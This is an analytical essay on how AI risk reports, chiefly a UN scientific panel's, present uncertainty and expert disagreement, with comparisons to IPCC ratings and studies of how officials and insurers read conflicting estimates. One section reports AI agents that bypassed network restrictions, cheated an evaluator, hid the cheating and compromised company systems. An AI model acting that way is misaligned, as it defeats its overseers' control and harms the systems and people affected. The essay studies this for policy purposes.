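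The panel then tries to ground this spread in a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The main text puts the median estimate of AI's contribution to American productivity at about 1.2% a year by 2030, but a footnote describes the same figure as the economists' median for productivity growth, without attributing that growth to AI. The difference matters because growth of 1.2% a year adds up to about 6% over five years. If AI caused all of it, the economists would be expecting over six times the conservative ten-year estimate in half the time.

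That footnote also attributes most of the disagreement to different views of how labour markets will absorb AI. A policymaker who reads only the main text will miss this explanation.

The two international assessments share some people and evidence, so a finding that appears in both may not have been reached independently. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its claims.

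### Young workers in America and Denmark

The UN panel reports that relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Danish data show near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

That is one possible explanation. Another is that the studies looked at different workers, since the American figure covers one age group in certain occupations and the panel mentions no such restriction for the Danish data. Bengio and colleagues summarise the early evidence as showing no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. Both findings could hold within a single country, without any difference in institutions.

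An IPCC-style version might read as follows. This is an illustration, and the ratings are invented:

> Employment among American workers aged 22–25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms (limited evidence, medium agreement). AI has had almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark (limited evidence, medium agreement). Differences between institutions explain this contrast (limited evidence, low agreement).

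The main gain is that the explanation becomes a separate claim with its own rating, so readers can accept both measurements and still doubt that institutions explain the difference. The rating would also require a traceable account, which should show whether the two studies covered comparable workers.

The ratings have drawbacks too. A reader could take "limited evidence" to mean that the American study was badly done, when it may be a careful study that nobody has repeated. Agreement is also hard to rate when the panel cites only one study per country. The authors would have to ask other economists what they think of each study or rely on their own impressions. The new version still doesn't show who disagrees about the role of institutions, or why.

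### The September brief on loss of control

The UN panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about an incident at the AI developer OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

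The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that the brief does not predict such an event, "nor does it treat that uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". This position is sensible because the probability could be high or low when there are no reliable estimates.

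The brief's description of the disagreement is hard to interpret. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes a passage in which some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction "plausible" and others dismiss them as "highly unlikely". Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% could use either phrase, so a reader can't tell whether the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

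Probability estimates also depend on how loss of control is defined. The UN panel's press release says control is lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The OpenAI incident arguably met the UN panel's definition for a while, but not the stricter one, because people stopped it. An expert could therefore give very different probabilities under the two definitions without changing any belief about AI.

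Here is an IPCC-style illustration, again with invented ratings:

> AI agents bypassed security controls and compromised parts of two companies' systems in 2026 (robust evidence, high agreement). Goals that conflicted with human intentions were a main cause (medium evidence, medium agreement). More capable agents will cause a severe loss of human control (limited evidence, low agreement; no likelihood assigned).

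This version rates what happened, its cause and what might happen next separately. Rating the cause separately is useful because Tucker and colleagues dispute the panel's interpretation. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do and that corporate oversight failed. The illustration shows that people agree more about the events than about the cause. The last rating has no confidence level, in line with the IPCC's rule for such findings.

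But the rewritten version omits the panel's warning that uncertainty should not reassure readers. No term on the IPCC's scales expresses this, and a minister reading quickly could take "limited evidence, low agreement" to mean there is little to worry about. The panel would need to keep the warning in a sentence beside the ratings.

The panel could also publish experts' estimates without endorsing them, with a separate median for each camp, as in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel's statement that no reliable estimate of likelihood is available. That is a fair judgement about the evidence, but the panel could still report what experts believe, clearly labelled as opinion. Newspapers might print only the highest figure, but coverage can be inconsistent without numbers too. The UN's own press release led with risk factors coming together, while the headline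 of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) a day later focused on the panel's warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric.

### What the EU code accepts

Governments also receive risk estimates from AI developers, and the European Union (EU) specifies which formats are acceptable. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", or risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

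Signatories have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, using numbers, words or a mixture. The table applies the code's three examples to hazard A, loss of control, as if the invented panel worked for a developer:

| Format | Example in the code | Possible entry for hazard A |
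|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" | "Critical" |
| Matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| Matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros | 0.01–40%, with a range of damage |

A regulator could not tell from any of these entries that the panel had split into two groups. The score also combines probability and severity, even though the developer has to estimate both. Because the code sets no probability range for "unlikely", one developer could use the word for 30% and another for 3%.

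A probability distribution would give the regulator more detail, but one averaged across experts can't show whether they disagree. The phrase "another adequate format" appears to allow a chart with one dot per expert. However, a developer has little reason to volunteer evidence that its own staff disagree if a single word is enough.

The flexibility is understandable because methods for estimating AI risks are immature, and requiring exact probabilities could produce numbers that no evidence supports. A modest improvement would be to let developers choose their format but require them to define their terms and report any large disagreement among the people who made the estimate.

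### Arguments for and against an IPCC model

The simplest argument for adopting the IPCC's scheme is that readers would know what "likely" means. Both international assessments use the word without defining it, so readers can't compare their findings or tell whether a finding has become more probable since the previous edition. Translation makes this worse, because the UN publishes the executive summary of the panel's report in six languages, and each translator has to find a word for "likely" that suggests about the same probability. A band such as "66–100%" avoids this problem because it needs no translation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already uses fixed bands for forecasts about AI, so AI is not too new a subject for them.

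Traceability is at least as good a reason. If the UN panel had written a traceable account for its productivity figure, someone would probably have noticed that the main text and the footnote describe the figure differently. Such an account would also let readers check how the panel got from two employment studies to a conclusion about institutions.

Critics can reply that evidence about AI goes out of date too quickly. The IPCC takes years to complete an assessment. The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double 12 times in seven years, a more than 4,000-fold increase.

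Ratings can also go out of date within a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. By September, the UN panel was reporting on the OpenAI incident. The February finding may still hold under its strict definition, but its authors would need to re-examine it, and a reader who found an old "high confidence" rating might not realise this.

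This is a good argument for dating every rating but a weaker one for omitting ratings, because an unrated sentence goes out of date just as fast. The panel already plans to update its report during the year, and it lists earlier versions of its brief when it posts new ones. It could do the same for ratings and explain each change.

The shortage of independent studies is a more serious problem, because the IPCC's strongest ratings depend on them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the companies that build advanced AI largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Economic studies mainly cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Ten papers that all rely on one company's data would look like robust evidence if authors merely counted them.

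An honest panel might therefore have to write "limited evidence" beside most of its important findings, and readers learn little from a rating that rarely changes. The agreement rating would still vary, because experts may all accept one poorly studied finding and disagree sharply about another. Publishing separate ratings could thus be worthwhile even if nearly all the evidence is thin.

Both AI assessments could adopt published scales without giving governments approval over their text. Currently, the UN panel's findings need no UN approval, and Bengio's writing team has full discretion over its text. Opponents may also fear that an official vocabulary would invite governments to bargain over it, as they do when they approve IPCC summaries line by line. Governments nominate or appoint many of the people involved in the AI assessments, and they might take more interest in the wording if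 "medium agreement" became "high agreement" just before an important vote.

Excluding governments from the drafting would not make the wording neutral. The UN panel's definition of AI represents the consensus of its 40 experts, but Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that it revises earlier official definitions in a way that makes the people who design AI systems less visible. If so, the experts made a political choice in seeking wording they could all accept, even though no diplomats took part. A published agreement rating would not prevent this, but a record of which members objected, and to what, would let readers see what the consensus had left out.

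## What policymakers take from hedged, ranged and divided findings

Publishing experts' disagreements helps a minister only if the minister notices them, understands them and still trusts the panel. Researchers have studied trust far more than understanding. Their participants have mostly been students and online volunteers, sometimes professionals, and hardly ever people who set policy.

### Reactions to conflict and imprecision

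People generally prefer vague sources that agree to sources that conflict, but Smithson found an exception for bad outcomes. Participants clearly avoided conflicting sources when the outcome was good. When it was bad, their preferences split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was highly probable, they favoured the conflicting sources. They considered conflicting sources less credible in either case. Readers of a divided report on catastrophe may therefore be willing to hear both sides and still think less of the experts.

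Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, tested the difference with sea-level forecasts. They showed 130 students three pairs of projections for ports in southern California over the next 50 years:

| Pair | First scientist | Second scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 10 inches | 40 inches |
| Imprecise | 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches |
| Both | 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches |

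All three pairs run from 10 to 40 inches and average 25. The students gave similar best estimates for each, but were most confident with the imprecise pair and least confident with the conflicting one. They also rated the imprecise pair highest and the conflicting pair lowest on seven of eight qualities, including credibility and completeness.

The students then gave their own range of likely values. With the imprecise pair, the typical student more or less repeated the scientists' 10–40 inches. With the pair that was both imprecise and conflicting, the typical range was about a third narrower.

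In a second study, 937 people, most of them from an online panel, each saw one of 30 pairs of ranges. They rated overlapping ranges much like forecasts that agreed. They rated ranges that only touched, or had a gap between them, like flat contradictions. Lopsided pairs led people to give narrower ranges and lower best estimates.

In the invented panel, one discipline's range for hazard A, loss of control, is 10–40% and the other's is 0.01–0.5%. The ranges do not overlap, and they are lopsided. If people treat probabilities as they treat inches of water, readers will see that the panel is divided but underestimate how far apart its members are.

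People's dislike of conflicting estimates may also depend on whether they can compare them with vague ones. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants overwhelmingly avoided a lottery with conflicting odds when the alternative was the same lottery with vague odds. When the alternative was a small certain payment, they treated conflicting and vague odds alike. The researchers suggest that people who see only conflicting odds turn them into a range, so 25% from one source and 75% from another become between 25% and 75%.

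A minister usually reads one report, with no vaguer version to compare it with, and so might mistake a panel's disagreement for imprecision. The minister would then miss the disagreement even though the panel had published it. However, the students in Benjamin and Budescu's study reacted differently to conflict and imprecision even in the first pair they saw, so people don't always treat the two as the same.

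### How insurers price disagreement

Insurers spend money based on experts' probabilities, although they are not policymakers. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurers, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane. Each severely damaged home would cost $100,000. Two firms of risk modellers supplied the annual probability. The firms either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5–2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%.

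These are the average yearly premiums for a one-year contract (geometric means):

| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Premiums were 25% higher with the shared range than with the precise estimate, and 30% higher with the conflicting estimates. Averaging probably explains some of this increase. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who averaged the figures would expect to pay out $1,250 per home, 25% more than at 1%.

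Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they subtracted an expected loss of $1,125 instead of $1,250. With the correct figure, the average margin above the expected loss is $857 for the shared range and $823 for the conflicting estimates, compared with $632 for the precise estimate. Insurers still charged extra for uncertainty, but the extra is more than a third smaller than published.

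The error does not affect the comparison between conflict and imprecision, because both have the same midpoint. Overall, insurers charged 4.5% more under conflict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For fires they charged 8% less, which was barely statistically significant. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, found signs of conflict aversion among 78 French actuaries, so the evidence from professionals is mixed.

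The insurers' opinions of the modellers are more relevant to an expert panel than the insurers' prices. For fires, all the insurers considered the two firms competent when both estimated 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, disagreement didn't visibly lower the share, which was 66% when the firms agreed and 69% when they disagreed.

The difference may come from what insurers expected. Most considered conflicting fire estimates unusual. For hurricanes, more were surprised by precise agreement (52%) than by conflict (46%). Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, while hurricane estimates depend on which climate model the firm uses. People seem to blame experts for disagreeing mainly when they think the data should have settled the question.

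There is even less data on AI catastrophes than on hurricanes, so in this respect they resemble hurricanes more than house fires. A panel might therefore protect its credibility by explaining why experts could reasonably disagree before showing that they do. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because each combination of hazard and estimate had fewer than 30 insurers.

### Disagreement and public trust

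Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, collected 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each compared a scientific message that mentioned uncertainty with one that didn't. Disagreement among scientists had a negative effect, such as lower belief or credibility, in 17 of the 48 publications they reviewed, and a positive effect in none. Numerical uncertainty, such as a range or a probability, had only positive effects or no effect.

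The case for publishing a range without the disagreement behind it may be weaker than it looks. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. They found that disagreement made attitudes more negative by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Neither had a clear effect on credibility.

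An effect of 0.12 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 45th percentile. Gustafson and Rice counted results by direction, and many of their studies were small, so the newer figures are a better guide to how much a panel could lose, which seems to be very little on average.

A fall in belief can also be the right response, since readers should be less sure of a claim that half the experts reject. Gustafson and Rice counted a fall in belief as a negative effect because they were interested in persuasion, and they left out experiments on whether people had understood the message. Their review therefore can't show whether readers learned that the scientists disagreed.

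Reactions also depend on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested 2,247 Americans and found that disagreement had some negative effects for climate change, but none for genetically modified food labelling or machinery hazards. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, link people's reactions to whether the evidence fits their existing beliefs.

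In another experiment described in the 2020 review, researchers told people that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because they suspected near-unanimous experts of colluding. An AI panel that hid its disagreements to seem authoritative could therefore alienate readers who distrust scientists, the group it most needs to persuade.

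Most of this research concerns ordinary members of the public. A minister has advisers, and can ask the panel what it meant.

### Officials given words or numbers

Critics of numerical probabilities worry that figures look more scientific than they are and make decision-makers rash. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security officials, most of them senior military officers. The first group of 208 read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local security forces. Some officials saw the analysts' probabilities in words and others in numbers. In the rescue scenario, for example, the hostages were described either as "likely" to be at the suspected location or as having a 65% chance of being there.

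Averaged over all the scenarios, numbers made no clear difference to this group's support for acting. The one significant result among nine comparisons was for a version of the rescue with middling odds, where support fell by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. One result in nine could be luck, but a second group of 199 officials read only that version and reacted in the same way:

| Second group's average support (out of 7) | Words | Numbers |
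|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

The numbers made officials more cautious about this rescue and did not significantly increase support for acting in any scenario. The officials may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, or the figure may have drawn their attention to the 35% chance that the hostages were elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

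More willingness to wait on hazard A would help if a government used the time to find out why the two disciplines differ, but it could be dangerous if AI systems became much more capable in the meantime.

Friedman and colleagues found that when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them. This matters more for panel members than for ministers, because overconfident experts on both sides would make a split look wider than it should.

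These officials read one assessment at a time, so the experiment didn't test disagreement. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, came closer to testing it by dividing analysts' confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. National security professionals responded differently to each part when they evaluated decisions. This suggests officials can use information about the spread of opinion separately from information about the evidence. The IPCC's confidence levels prevent this by merging the two. But a wide spread can mean either two camps or a smooth range of views.

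Training may help too. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved how well national security officials judged uncertainty, in a study of 1,894 people. A panel could open a briefing with a two-minute explanation, though nobody knows whether it would help officials read a chart of divided expert opinion.

Other recent experiments with policymakers address broader questions. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a survey experiment with 1,713 local policymakers in the United States on how they weigh features of evidence when deciding whether to recommend expanding a policy. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases* describes one with 232 elected local officials on whether evidence changes their views. No published experiment appears to have shown policymakers a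 divided expert estimate of an AI risk.

### Whether hedging makes reports unreadable

Critics of IPCC-style language argue that it buries important findings under qualifications. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 uncertainty terms in the physical-science report of the IPCC's fifth assessment, of which 1,979 were confidence levels and 1,212 were likelihood terms.

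In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence levels were low or medium. The average was 3.3 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), just above medium. Of the likelihood terms, 58% were "likely" or "unlikely", the widest bands on the scale apart from "more likely than not". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" for a field with overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate.

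The average rating is a misleading measure of what climate scientists know, because it leaves out the well-supported findings that authors state as facts without a rating. A single fact can also lead to several ratings of low or medium confidence. For example, the summary states as a fact that the climate system has taken up extra energy since the Industrial Revolution, then rates ten possible contributors, six of them at low or medium confidence.

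A hurried reader of an IPCC report could take a missing confidence term as a sign of uncertainty, so Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suggest giving established facts their own top rating. They also blame political attacks for some of the IPCC's caution, since its authors know that opponents will exploit any mistake.

In 2016, Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues used standard readability formulas to compare the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers from 1990 to 2014 with newspaper and scientific coverage. The summaries were much harder to read than the coverage, and their difficulty changed little over the period.

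The timing suggests that the official uncertainty terms are not the main reason the summaries are hard to read. The IPCC had no common uncertainty guidance until 2000, so if the terms were the main cause, readability scores should have become noticeably worse after that. But readability formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so they can't show whether a minister understands "medium confidence".

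Poor drafting explains at least some of the difficulty. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues quote a passage on future warming that fits four likelihood terms, five confidence levels and the code names of several emissions scenarios into three sentences. The same information is much easier to follow in a table:

| Warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900 | Emissions scenario | Likelihood | Confidence |
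|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5°C | All but the lowest | Likely (66–100%) | High |
| More than 2°C | The two highest | Likely (66–100%) | High |
| More than 2°C | The lowest | Unlikely (0–33%) | Medium |
| More than 4°C | All but the highest | Unlikely (0–33%) | High |
| More than 4°C | The highest | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Medium |

The table keeps every rating and adds the probability bands. The arrangement of the terms made the original hard to read, and an AI panel could avoid that mistake without giving up calibrated language.

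The surrounding text can also change what a term means to readers. Kause and colleagues found that IPCC authors themselves gave wider probability ranges for "likely" and "very unlikely" when the terms appeared in IPCC sentences than when they stood alone.

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built new scales of probability words from evidence about how people interpret them. Readers understood these scales better than the ones that the IPCC and American and British intelligence bodies were using. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's words would therefore cause some avoidable misunderstanding, even if it drafted its findings well.

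### What journalists and AI summaries leave out

Most people who hear about an expert report never read it. Luke Collins and Brigitte Nerlich examined 1,906 English-language news articles about the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. Only 272 (14%) conveyed that the IPCC was using a deliberate scale of uncertainty terms. Readers of the other 86% were not told that "very likely" meant a probability of at least 90%.

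Headlines about the UK's forecasts of AI cyberattacks dropped such terms too. A journalist may not realise that an ordinary-looking word carries a number.

AI summaries can also make broader claims than the texts they summarise. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten AI models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made overly broad claims even when told to be accurate, and three did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries written by people.

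A typical change was from the past tense to the present. If a study found that a treatment "was effective" in its patients, a summary might say that the treatment "is effective", which sounds like a claim about everyone. Similarly, "five of ten experts expect" could become "experts expect", and a minister who relied on the summary would not learn that only half the experts expected the outcome.

Peters and Chin-Yee did not test expert panels or calibrated terms, so we don't know how often AI summaries leave out a disagreement. The models they tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. But in their study, the newer models tended to be less accurate on this measure than the older ones.

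Before publication, a panel could ask several current AI models to summarise the draft, then check whether the summaries still include the split in views. If it is missing, the panel can move it closer to the main claim in the draft and try again.

### Layered formats

A layered format puts the most important information first and adds detail for readers who want it. The IPCC already does this with short headline statements, a Summary for Policymakers, a technical summary and full chapters. But it describes uncertainty mostly in the lower layers. None of the four headline statements that Herrando-Pérez and colleagues examined includes an uncertainty term, and only 10 of the 19 highlighted boxes in the Summary for Policymakers do.

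This works reasonably well when the headline is an established fact, as it often is in climate science. It would work badly for hazard A, loss of control, because the most important thing to know about it is that the experts disagree. A headline that gave only the panel's median would omit this disagreement.

The panel could put the dispute in the top layers instead:

| Layer | What the panel would publish on hazard A | What researchers have tested |
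|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Experts are sharply divided over whether AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe within ten years." | How stated disagreement affects belief and trust, mostly among the public |
| Numbers | "Five of the ten put the probability at 10–40%, and the other five at 0.5% or less." | Numbers against words, on the public and on officials; two separate ranges only for sea-level rise |
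| Reason | "They disagree mainly about whether tests of current AI systems predict how future systems will behave." | Apparently no direct test on policymakers |
| Distribution | A chart with one dot per expert, grouped by discipline | Graphs of a single distribution; apparently no test of a chart with two camps of AI experts |

The second layer has the best support. In experiments, printing numbers beside uncertainty words clearly improved the public's understanding, and officials who saw numbers did not become rash. But those experiments used one probability for each event. When a sentence gives two very different probabilities for the same event, some readers may average them.

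The third layer might prevent this, because readers who know why two groups disagree have less reason to assume that the truth is in the middle. It might also protect the experts' credibility. Insurers thought worse of modellers who disagreed about house fires but not of those who disagreed about hurricanes, and a sentence about the lack of precedents could lead readers to expect disagreement about AI. Both ideas are plausible, but the insurers already knew about hurricanes from years of experience, and one sentence may not have the same effect.

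Each layer also adds a place where inconsistencies can arise, such as the mismatch between the main text and the footnote on productivity in the UN panel's report.

Researchers could test the whole format fairly cheaply. They could give some officials the layered version of hazard A, others the range "0.01–40%", and the rest "limited evidence, low agreement". They would then ask each official whether the panel is split, how far apart its members are, who is on each side, and whether they disagree about facts or values. Only the layered version contains all four answers, so researchers would learn how many of them officials take in from reading it. Recruitment is feasible, since more than 95% of the officials whom Friedman and colleagues invited through military colleges took part.
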